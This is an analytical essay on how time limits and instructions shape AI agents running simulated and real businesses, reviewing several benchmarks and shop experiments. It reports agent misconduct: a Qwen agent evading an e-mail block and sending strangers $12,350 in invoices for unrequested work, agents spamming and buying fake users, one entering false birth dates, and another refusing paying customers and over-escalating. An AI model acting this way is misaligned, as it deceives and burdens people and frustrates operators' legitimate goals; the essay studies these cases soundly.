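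Final cash also can't show how the agents' choices shifted, which was the original question. Suppose two agents are given 50 days and both finish with $700,000. One failed to plan for the deadline and spent $300,000 on research that would have paid off on day 200. The other planned for the deadline by avoiding research, but carried out its plan poorly and wasted $300,000 on badly aimed advertising.

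Existing logs may show whether agents act differently when they expect a longer run. Chen and colleagues published the action logs of all their experiments, so the first 50 days of each 500-day run can be compared with a 50-day run. Their simulator produces the same underlying events when given the same random seed. For example, an agent that keeps paying for market research discovers the hidden customer groups in the same order in every run. If the short and long runs used the same seed, anyone could compare how much a model spent on research by day 50 when it expected to stop there and when it expected 450 more days. With about three long runs per model, only a large difference would stand out.

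### Why the start of a long run is not a short run

Another way to compare periods is to read the score of a long run at an earlier date, without doing separate short runs. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a simulated football club to manage for 20 years and scored them on a combination of trophies, growth in the club's worth and the value of its players. In one of the three versions of the football world, the ranking after five years barely correlated with the final one (0.19). DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter test would have ranked the models differently.

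That is true of a test that stops the same runs early, but it may not be true of one that tells the agents they have five years, because they might then manage those years differently. A manager with 20 years can spend money on a youth academy and wait for the players to grow up, while one with five should probably buy players who are already good.

In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, agents have 24 hours to improve their solutions to problems in machine-learning research. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on average for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead after that. Astra's early lead doesn't show that it would win with a three-hour limit, because every agent knew it had 24 hours and saw the remaining time after each submission. With only three hours, Fable 5.1 might have spent less time experimenting and submitted something good sooner.

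Wang and colleagues also measured how the agents changed as a known end date approached. They counted how often each model invested in facilities or its academy, which take years to pay off, and compared the last four years with years 2 to 16. Fable 5, which had the highest average score, cut these investments from 2.4 a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Across the 15 models, those that cut more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Within each version of the football world, the correlation was only about 0.3.

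Some models cut back on building as the end date approaches, which is consistent with the arithmetic, and the better ones seem to do it more. They may be responding to the end date, but every run lasted 20 years, so it is also possible that a well-managed club has less left to build by year 17 and its manager would have cut back anyway. Telling some agents that they had 40 years and watching what they did in years 17 to 20 would help to separate the two explanations.

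### Deadlines in negotiations

Sehgal and colleagues varied how many minutes two agents had to negotiate a job contract. The agents, a hiring manager and a job candidate, had to agree on seven terms, including salary, holiday and starting date. Each had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth, and some trades benefited both sides. The simulator timed every message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute.

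The table shows how often pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal, with 100 negotiations for each combination.

| Time limit | Limit stated once, at the start | Remaining time shown at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 33% |
| 6 minutes | 11% | 56% |

A typical message of about 90 words used up 36 seconds, so even the shortest limit allowed six or seven messages. That should have been enough to reach a deal, since 99% of pairs reached one when the limit was five messages.

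Agents with six minutes did much better than agents with four, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from planning differently. The agents with six minutes were told they had longer, and they also had two more minutes in which they could reach an agreement by chance. Even an agent that ignored the limit would close more deals in six minutes than in four.

A cleaner comparison varied how the same deadline was presented. Reminding the agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency worked better than a countdown. The reminder did not include how much time was left, so Sehgal and colleagues infer that part of the agents' difficulty was turning time pressure into a decision to settle.

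Repeating only the total limit raised GPT-5.1's rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for a countdown in the same batch of tests. In another batch, the agents had instructions to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move, and the effect depended on the model.

| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown | Told to keep track of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
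| GPT-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Little of this failure should carry over to a simulated shop, where the agent usually sees the date. The shop agent also has to manage stock, customers and investments, while the negotiators had only one deal to make. The models tested date from 2025.

Wording matters more in a business test. An instruction such as "you have only three days, so act quickly" combines a time limit with an order to hurry. If the agent then orders less stock or settles for a worse price, the tester can't tell whether it planned for three days or reacted to the tone. The word "only" might have this effect by itself.

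### Games that may end after any round

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* varied how long two players could expect to keep playing each other. The players met in repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a fixed chance of being the last, and the language models were told that chance. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

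How likely must the end be before defecting pays? Suppose the other player cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for good, as one of the fixed strategies in the tournament did. If the chance of ending after each round is *p*, a match lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Then

*expected points from always cooperating = 3/p*

*expected points from always defecting = 5 + (1 − p)/p*

Cooperating is better whenever *p* is below 50%. The table compares these values with what the two more advanced models did. (The tournament also stopped every match at 30 rounds, which would lower the 10% figures slightly.)

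| Chance of ending after each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behavior largely matched the calculation. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, cooperation was still profitable, and Gemini cooperated a little less. At 75%, it almost never cooperated. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least profitable.

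The percentages are hard to compare because each tournament ran only once, over five phases, and strategies that scored well received more copies in the next phase. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase, so its 96% comes from the first two. By the fourth phase, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other seven used a strategy that opens by defecting, which gave Gemini little reason to cooperate. Counting only the opening moves of the first phase would remove this problem, because at that point the players differ only in what they know about the ending.

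Both models are small and old, and an agent dealing with a supplier has many more than two choices. But the finding that two models can react in opposite ways to the same shorter future probably applies to agents running businesses too. A tester who found that one model became less honest in a three-day business would have no reason to expect the same of another company's model.

### How models represent and estimate time

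Some researchers have looked for the effect of a period in the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) examined seven models and found that they represent periods from one day to 500 years along a roughly logarithmic scale. Distance on such a scale depends on ratio, so three days and 90 days, which differ by a factor of 30, are farther apart than 90 days and a year, which differ by a factor of about four. If these representations guide an agent's choices, it may treat the second pair as more alike, even though the difference in days is about three times as large.

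Researchers can also change the representation directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal computations, a technique called steering. At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. When the model wrote freely, its advice moved from handling the most urgent problem toward longer-term strategy. Stronger steering made the text worse.

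Steering offers business tests a way to change how far ahead a model looks without changing the prompt. Reading the model's internal representation of the period could also reveal whether an agent has taken in that it has 90 days. But a model can represent a period without using it to make decisions. When offered two sums of money with a deadline, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered mostly picked whichever came first in the list. Nobody has shown that these methods change what an agent does over weeks of running a business.

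Agents predict their own working time poorly. Before starting a set of mostly technical tasks, Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, overestimated its working time by an average factor of 3.1, counting only the 124 tasks it completed well. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, overestimated by an average factor of 9.9 on 136 such tasks. When asked afterwards how long they had worked, agents with a tool that reported the elapsed time were almost always right.

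Misjudging how long its own work takes makes little difference to an agent in a simulation where the calendar moves only when the agent acts, but it could matter a lot in a business that runs in real time. An agent with 24 hours left may not attempt a two-hour improvement to its website if it expects the work to take 20 hours. An observer might put this down to short-sightedness when the agent has misjudged its own speed.

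### A test that changes only the stated period

To find out how the stated period changes what an agent does, a tester could give the same model the same simulated business many times, with the same opening money, suppliers, prices and random events. The instructions would differ only in how long they say the agent will run the business, which would be three days for some agents and 90 for others. The tester would then compare what the two groups did in the first three days, which both groups complete.

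| Choice in the first three days | What a competent manager with three days would do | What a competent manager with 90 days would do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Avoid anything that can't pay for itself by day three | Invest where the money comes back well before day 90 |
| Stock | Order only what can arrive and sell in time | Order normally |
| Price | Sell whatever stock is on hand | Try different prices and learn from the sales |
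| Promises | Offer suppliers no future orders | Offer future orders it intends to place |
| Idle time | Stop once nothing more can pay off | Keep looking for improvements |

An agent that made the same choices in both groups would be ignoring the length of its period. Changing its choices in the direction shown would be sound planning. False promises would be misconduct in either group, and comparing the groups would show whether a shorter period makes them more common.

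The shared days matter because the stated and actual periods normally change together. Suppose an agent lies to a supplier on one day in ten, whatever it has been told about the length of the run. Three-day runs will contain 0.3 lies on average and 90-day runs nine, simply because the longer runs have more days. A tester who counted lies per run would wrongly conclude that a longer period makes the agent less honest. Dividing by the number of days fixes this error, but it can't correct for other changes that come with a longer run, such as a full context, a changed market or a business in trouble. On day two, none of these has happened yet, so the agents differ only in how long they expect to continue.

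The tester could save money by telling the second group it has 90 days and stopping it on day three. Both groups would then run for the same length of time, which would separate the stated period from the actual one. But the balances would be misleading, because an agent that sensibly bought stock for the coming weeks would look like a worse manager than one that did nothing.

Telling the agent it has 90 days and then stopping after three would also be dishonest, and that can spoil later tests. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered parts of the published Vending-Bench paper, so future models may well read about such a test and stop believing the number of days they are given. In a real shop, stopping early would also harm suppliers, because the tester would make the agent break promises it had meant to keep. Warning the agent that the run may end early is more honest, but it changes what is being tested.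 An agent that thinks it has a 10% chance of closing each day should expect to last about ten days, and it would be right to plan for far fewer than 90.

The straightforward solution, which is also affordable, is to let the 90-day runs last 90 days and use only their first three days for the comparison. Andon Labs' fee estimates for a simulated year of vending work out to about $26 a quarter for GPT-6 Sol and $200 for GPT-6 Astra, if fees rise in proportion to time. The tester would need more than the three to five runs usual in this field. For example, each group needs about 23 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of agents that make a false promise. Twenty-three 90-day runs would cost roughly $600 with GPT-6 Sol and $4,600 with Astra.

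Given the results of the negotiation experiments, both groups should see the remaining days in the same form, without words like "only" or "urgent". A third group given 91 days would show how much the results change when the number is different but the best plan is nearly the same. The tester should also check that the agent knows how long it has, but should ask in a copy of the run, because GPT-5.1 negotiated differently when merely told to keep track of time.

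Comparing agents over three shared days can't show what they do as an end date approaches. A tester could study that by stopping a 90-day run on day 80 and making two copies, each with the same stock, money, notes and history. The tester would tell one agent that the business still closes on day 90, and the other that the owner has extended the period by 90 days. If only the first then stopped restocking or began to refuse refunds, the end date would be the cause. Comparing a 90-day agent with a one-year agent on day 80 would again mix several causes, because they would have built different businesses by then.

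## Real businesses run by agents for one to four days

Three tests in 2026 gave agents real money and one to four days to run a business with it. They show whether an agent can find paying customers in a real market, and how it behaves when it can't. Every agent within a test had the same amount of time, so the results can't show what the agents would have done with more. Andon Labs ran the longest test, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench). Bottleneck Labs, a company reporting on its own experiments, ran the other two.

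### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In MMM-Bench, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and had to think up something to sell. According to Faisal, every business had a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, e-mail and an account with Stripe, which processes card payments. An agent could start sub-agents to share the work, but no human was supposed to help.

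Andon Labs set four rules. Agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to make refunds easy, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Without the delivery rule, an agent in such a short test could take payment for something due the next week and finish with the money and none of the costs. The rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an order placed on the last day can still fall due after the test ends. It also excludes any business that needs more than a day to make its product.

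The table shows the result Andon Labs published for each business, the revenue Faisal reports, and, for comparison, a business that did nothing.

| Model | Results of the five businesses | Sales | Revenue | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No activity | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | 0 | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | 11 | $698 | −$203 |
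| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | 1 | $128 | −$256 |

Astra's five losses add up to $447, Fable's to $1,013 and Neon's to $1,282. Astra's lead over Neon is fairly solid, but much of its lead over Fable comes from one Fable business, Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been $128. The $113 difference between Astra's and Fable's average losses is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to luck.

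Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Same Day Funeral Programs spent about $841 on two sales totaling $338, or about $420 per sale against $169 in revenue. Rescheck Desk, which prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, came much closer to breaking even. It spent about $450 on four sales totaling $316, or about $113 per sale against $79 in revenue. The spending figures are each business's revenue plus its loss.

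Rescheck Desk lost $134 in 77 hours. Whether it would have made money in a longer run depends on how much of the $450 it spent was a one-off cost. If $150 went on setting up the business and on advertisements from which the agent learned what not to do, each sale cost $75 to win and made a profit of $4. At four sales every 77 hours, the business would recover the $150 in about 30 days. If only $100 was a one-off cost, each sale cost $87.50 to win, which is more than it brought in, and the business would lose more money the longer it ran.

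All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, Fable's 11 sales came from about 650 clicks. If 4% of those people had bought at the same average price, and the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and made a combined loss of roughly $70 instead of $1,013. Most of Fable's loss therefore came from failing to turn visitors into buyers.

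Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. Fable's revenue covered 41% of what its businesses spent, which is some support for "close", but that spending excludes the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour test, model fees averaged about $400 per agent. If Fable's fees were similar, its businesses lost about $600 each including those fees, and better advertising alone would not have made them profitable.

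### Astra and the case for doing nothing

All 15 businesses lost money, so one that never opened would have beaten them by keeping its $1,000, provided it owed no compulsory fee. The best, Astra's Exhibit Volume, lost $18. Vending-Bench 2 charges an idle agent $2 a day, but a similar charge wouldn't have changed the ranking in MMM-Bench, because every business would have paid it.

Astra reached much the same conclusion during the test. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". But according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs also thought the calculation came more from pessimism than from data.

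Astra did better than Fable, which tried much harder and found customers but lost more than twice as much. The 15 losses don't prove that trying was a mistake, because a gamble that usually fails can still be worthwhile. If each business had an 18% chance of making a profit, 15 losses in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. With an average loss of $183, trying would be worthwhile at those odds only if a successful business made more than about $830. That seems a lot to earn in 77 hours from a start of $1,000, so spending very little was a reasonable strategy if only the score mattered.

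Astra had too little evidence to establish this, however. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising. Fable paid at most about $2.65 a click, and at that price $65 buys about 25 clicks. A business that sold to 1.7% of its visitors would still have about a two-in-three chance of selling nothing to 25 of them. Astra's lack of sales also doesn't prove that nobody wanted to buy, because it turned some customers away. According to Faisal, it applied the delivery rule too strictly and refused people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was free within the 24 hours.

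The short period may explain some of this caution, including the low spending on advertisements, because an agent can use what it learns from a failed advertisement only in the time that remains. Over a full quarter, Astra could have spent the same $65 several times and still had weeks to profit from what it learned. The cutoff may also have hurt sales more because it came before Christmas. The businesses opened on November 30 and closed on December 3, so any business with a seasonal product missed the three busiest weeks.

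Astra's other refusals have no obvious link to the period. It would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a test meant to run without any. An agent that believes it has no authority to sign an agreement should believe the same in a year-long test. The period also can't explain why only Astra was so cautious, since all three models had 77 hours. Fable's businesses spent nearly four times as much as Astra's, and Neon's about three times as much. The period may still have made caution more profitable.

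OpenAI's models don't seem to be timid in every business. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance on Andon Labs' own leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a vending machine for a year. This doesn't show that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra would have been bolder over a longer period, because the models are different and the simulated business has ready-made customers and no terms of service.

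Neon made the opposite mistake. It completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". The ranking doesn't reflect any of this. Making up a birth date carries no penalty and may open an account that the business needs, while Astra could have lost sales by refusing to accept terms of service.

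### One app and 24 hours

In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs put its first agent, named Saul, in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app for people with irritable bowel syndrome to record their visits to the toilet. The app was already on sale and had 61 users. Saul had full control of a Mac, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual payment card and unlimited tokens. The harness kept prompting it to continue, so it could not simply stop.

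Bottleneck Labs summarises the instruction as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." 褚 reports in *GPT-5.6当老板* (2026) that the full version was harsher. The agent was told that the 24 hours were the company's final review, and that the company would close for good and sell its assets unless revenue and the number of users grew substantially. Neither money left in the bank nor results after the deadline would count.

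Saul began sensibly by checking the cash, revenue, users and subscriptions, noting parts of the app to improve, and deciding that finding customers was a better use of the day than programming. Then it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta.

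One polite attempt nearly worked. Saul e-mailed the founder of a patients' forum for permission to mention the app there, and the founder agreed within a few hours. A bot check then blocked Saul from posting, so Saul asked the founder to post for it. He agreed again.

Other attempts were deceptive or intrusive. To raise the user count, Saul set up a $99.50 campaign for 50 testers on a service that pays people to test apps. It also arranged an incentive for the testers to pay for the app, so the business would have been buying its own sales. And it sent many unwanted e-mails to people who had signed up to try early versions of the app.

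In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times. It first offered a discounted plan at $4.99 a year to people who already knew the app, cut the price again a few hours later, and made the app free just before the deadline. Bottleneck Labs writes that the agent "panicked", but the final cut also makes sense given Saul's instruction, under which users mattered as well as revenue. A free app attracts more users, and subscription income after the deadline didn't count.

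The day ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 in the accounts. The money spent equals the price of the tester campaign. If any of the five new users were paid testers, the real gain was smaller. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, which presumably includes the model's fees.

Some of the failure came from technical faults rather than commercial judgement. The bank's service for issuing cards was broken, a fault that Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested for properly. The web browser also used up the computer's memory without the agent noticing, and the agent lost three hours to the resulting crash, an eighth of the whole period. Over three months, the same crash would take up about 0.1% of the time, and the agent could have waited for someone to repair the card service.

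### Seven agents and 72 hours

For its second test, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models a computer, an e-mail address, a Stripe account and $300 each, with no existing business. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The test was meant to last 72 hours.

None of the agents earned anything from a customer, and the only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together the agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, an average of $51 each, while their model fees came to about $2,800. They sent 2,797 e-mails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their paid advertisements were shown only 76 times, far too few to test whether anyone wanted what they were selling.

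The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 opened a service called CodeProbe, which checked the quality of publicly available software. It e-mailed free reports to the software's owners. When it reached the limit on its e-mail account, it paid for a second e-mail service and sent another 113 messages before that service temporarily blocked it.

The agent then noticed that Stripe e-mails invoices to customers on the seller's behalf. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to strangers who had ordered nothing, for work it had not done. The invoices totaled $12,350, about 41 times its starting money. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was reasonable to send people who had received a free report a bill for a more thorough one. It called the invoices "a legitimate workaround for delivery". But unlike an ordinary advertisement,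 an invoice may make people think they owe money.

Grok 4.5 sold help with CVs under the name ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 job seekers' e-mail addresses from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and sent them repeated offers. Some recipients told it to stop, and one started a public discussion to complain about getting roughly three messages a day. After reaching its e-mail limit, Grok also used Stripe to send $81 in unsolicited invoices, bringing the two agents' total to $12,431. When Bottleneck Labs learned what was happening, it voided every invoice and stopped both runs before the planned 72 hours were up.

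GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the first test, was more restrained early in its second run. It offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours, sent 20 messages, got no reply and then started buying publicity. A 48-hour service was an odd choice for a business that would run for only 72 hours, because the agent could not be sure of finishing any order it took after the first day.

Almost every agent also chose to pause its work, or "sleep", for most of its time. The agent running on the model Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight, over half the period. Most of these businesses had almost no visitors and needed a better way to find customers, and 40 hours was enough time to try several. Sleeping can still make sense when an agent is waiting for replies or has nothing useful left to do.

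### The period, the instructions and the missing rules

The three tests differ in almost every respect that could affect an agent's conduct.

| | First Bottleneck Labs test | Second Bottleneck Labs test | MMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 24 hours | 72 hours | 77 hours |
| Agents | One | Seven models | Three models, five businesses each |
| Starting assets | A live app with 61 users, and $350 | $300 | $1,000 |
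| Instruction | Grow the business "now" or it will close | Make as much money as possible, "starting now" | Make the most profit |
| Value of unspent money | None | Kept | Kept |
| Rule on contacting strangers | None reported | None reported | Banned |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | $0 | $826 |

A short period doesn't seem to be enough to make agents send mass e-mails, even though an agent that will be gone in three days loses little by annoying people. The agents in MMM-Bench had only five hours more than the agents that sent them, and Faisal, who describes several lapses by Neon, mentions no mass e-mailing. The ban on contacting strangers may have prevented it, and so may the working advertising accounts, which gave agents another way to reach customers. MMM-Bench also used newer models, which might have sent fewer e-mails even without a ban.

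The Qwen agent's behaviour is also hard to explain by short-sightedness alone. Its second e-mail service blocked it during the run, so part of the penalty came well before the deadline. A far-sighted but purely selfish agent might then have slowed down to protect its remaining accounts, but this one looked for a way around the block. It might well have done the same in a 90-day run, with time to send many more invoices.

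The wording of Saul's instruction could explain its tester campaign at least as well as the deadline could. Unspent money counted for nothing, so spending $99.50 on paid testers could raise the number of users without hurting its result. In MMM-Bench, the same purchase would have lowered the score by $99.50. Saul was willing to pay for worthless users, while Astra was reluctant to pay for real ones. Both agents had short deadlines, but each agent's behavior was close to what its scoring rules rewarded.

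Bottleneck Labs blames the deadline more directly, writing that Saul turned to deceptive and harmful behaviour as the end approached. The timing fits that explanation, but Saul was also running out of honest options, having failed by the second half of the day to post on the main sites, place an advertisement or use its payment cards. An agent with 90 days and the same obstacles might have started e-mailing strangers at the same hour. The threat to close the company could also have contributed, since it gave Saul a reason to take desperate measures that a 24-hour limit alone would not.

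The price cuts look most like an end-of-period effect, because they became more extreme up to the last moment and gave up income that would have come later. But the instruction included the number of users as a measure of success, and an agent told to maximise revenue alone would have had no reason to make the app free at the end of the day.

Most agents in the second test were inactive for the majority of their time, even though they had a short period and an instruction to start immediately, so haste can't easily explain their long sleeps. Saul couldn't sleep like this in the first test because its harness kept prompting it to continue. If the second harness didn't, this difference alone could explain why Saul worked all day and most of the others slept.

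GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both Bottleneck Labs tests, one lasting 24 hours and the other 72, but the tests differed in more than length. In the first, it had an existing app, a threat of closure and a rule that made saving pointless, and the second had none of these. A fair comparison would give it GutCheck again with the same money and wording and change only the number of hours.

Even that would be difficult to arrange with a real business, because a tester can restart a simulated market but can't undo what real customers have experienced. The patients' forum has already heard about the app, the app's early testers have already received the unwanted e-mails, and job seekers who complained about ApplyBoost will be quicker to ignore the next offer. To compare periods in real trade, a tester would need many similar businesses running at the same time, with agents randomly assigned to run them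 for three days or 90.

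## Real shops run by agents for months

Andon Labs has also let agents run real shops for months. The first, in 2025, was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. These businesses ran long enough for staff, suppliers and returning customers to affect the results. But people kept helping the agents and, in the office shop, changing the software, so it is hard to credit the results to any one model.

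### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers about a month in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop with a mini-fridge, some baskets of goods and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from Anthropic's employees on Slack. Andon Labs' staff, who ran the test, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

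Claudius lost money, and many of its mistakes came from being too accommodating. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent sold a batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them and gave some goods away. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

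One customer asked why the shop gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A three-day test could easily have ended before the discounts returned and recorded a mistake that the agent had noticed and fixed.

The strangest episode lasted from March 31 to April 1, 2025. Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after deciding that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. A random three-day window in a 30-day month would have about a one-in-seven chance of overlapping a two-day episode. An agent that had been running for only three days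 might also have had too little history to go wrong in this way.

### The second phase

In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the shop did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on, and the shop expanded to have machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

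Anthropic had replaced the model twice by then, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5. The agent also had better tools, which let it see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a new procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

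Two more agents joined the business. One, Clothius, designed custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, was supposed to be a strict chief executive. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

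Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop's old and new set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters, who had not tired of pressing for deals, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the shop went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

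### Credit at two cents on the dollar

By the end of August 2025, Andon Labs was operating seven office machines, which had taken in a little over $14,000 from more than 500 users. It had tried six models and reported that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

One Claude Sonnet 4 agent was running a "Happy Hour" sale when a customer asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the combined sales of all seven machines. After somebody asked whether the agent could afford the Happy Hour orders, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled them, so the loss was never realized.

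If the customer had paid in cash and the test had ended that evening, the agent's balance would have been $1,000 higher, and a tester looking only at the balance would have counted the worst deal of the summer as a success.

### A gift shop and a café

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna monitors the shop, called Andon Market, through security cameras. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so their pay doesn't depend on Luna's judgement.

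The agent running the Stockholm café was named Mona and ran on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

| 2026 | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | More than $21,000 |
| First two weeks | Revenue growing, according to Luna | Sales of 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) |
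| May | – | Total sales above $5,700, less than $5,000 left |
| August | Some sales, no profit | – |
| September | About $60,000 left | – |
| November | – | No profit, fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

Some early coverage was enthusiastic. The figure of 44,000 kronor comes from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, whose title is based on two weeks of sales and doesn't account for costs. By May, Mona had spent most of its starting money, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. If the café's sales went into the same account, Mona had spent more than $21,700 to sell about $5,700 worth of coffee and food. Most of the spending was on one-off setup costs, so the café could still have become profitable if customers had kept coming.

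Too few customers came. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. Sales in the first two weeks had averaged about 3,100 kronor a day, or roughly 39 purchases if we assume 80 kronor each. On that assumption, daily purchases had fallen by about three quarters.

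The café stayed open from May to November, but less than $5,000 and a handful of sales a day could not have paid its baristas for that long, so Andon Labs presumably put in more money. An agent with no money beyond its starting budget and sales would almost certainly have gone bankrupt.

Luna's forecast for Andon Market was also too hopeful. In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-August, the shop still hadn't made a profit.

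A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September and found no other customers. According to the passages Slashdot quotes, the reporter tried to buy a can of Olipop soda. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell it, and Luna, speaking through a telephone on the counter, replied that the shop didn't stock lollipops. Screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

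The true loss may be larger than $40,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. At an assumed $20 an hour, they would have cost about $35,000 over the shop's first 22 weeks. That leaves little for rent, stock and a mural, so Andon Labs probably pays some of these costs from another account.

It's unclear how much of the loss was Luna's fault, because many new shops lose money in their first months and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager. The store lead also said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that the staff weren't pushing sales and only wanted to see what went right or wrong. But the choice of stock looks like a mistake that Luna failed to correct. In April, a *New York Times* reporter found an odd mixture of goods, including far too many candles and an imitation of Connect Four (the article appears in The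 Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). SFGate's reporter found a similar mixture five months later, with another imitation of Connect Four.

### Events that took weeks or months

One employee at Andon Market was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna only gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

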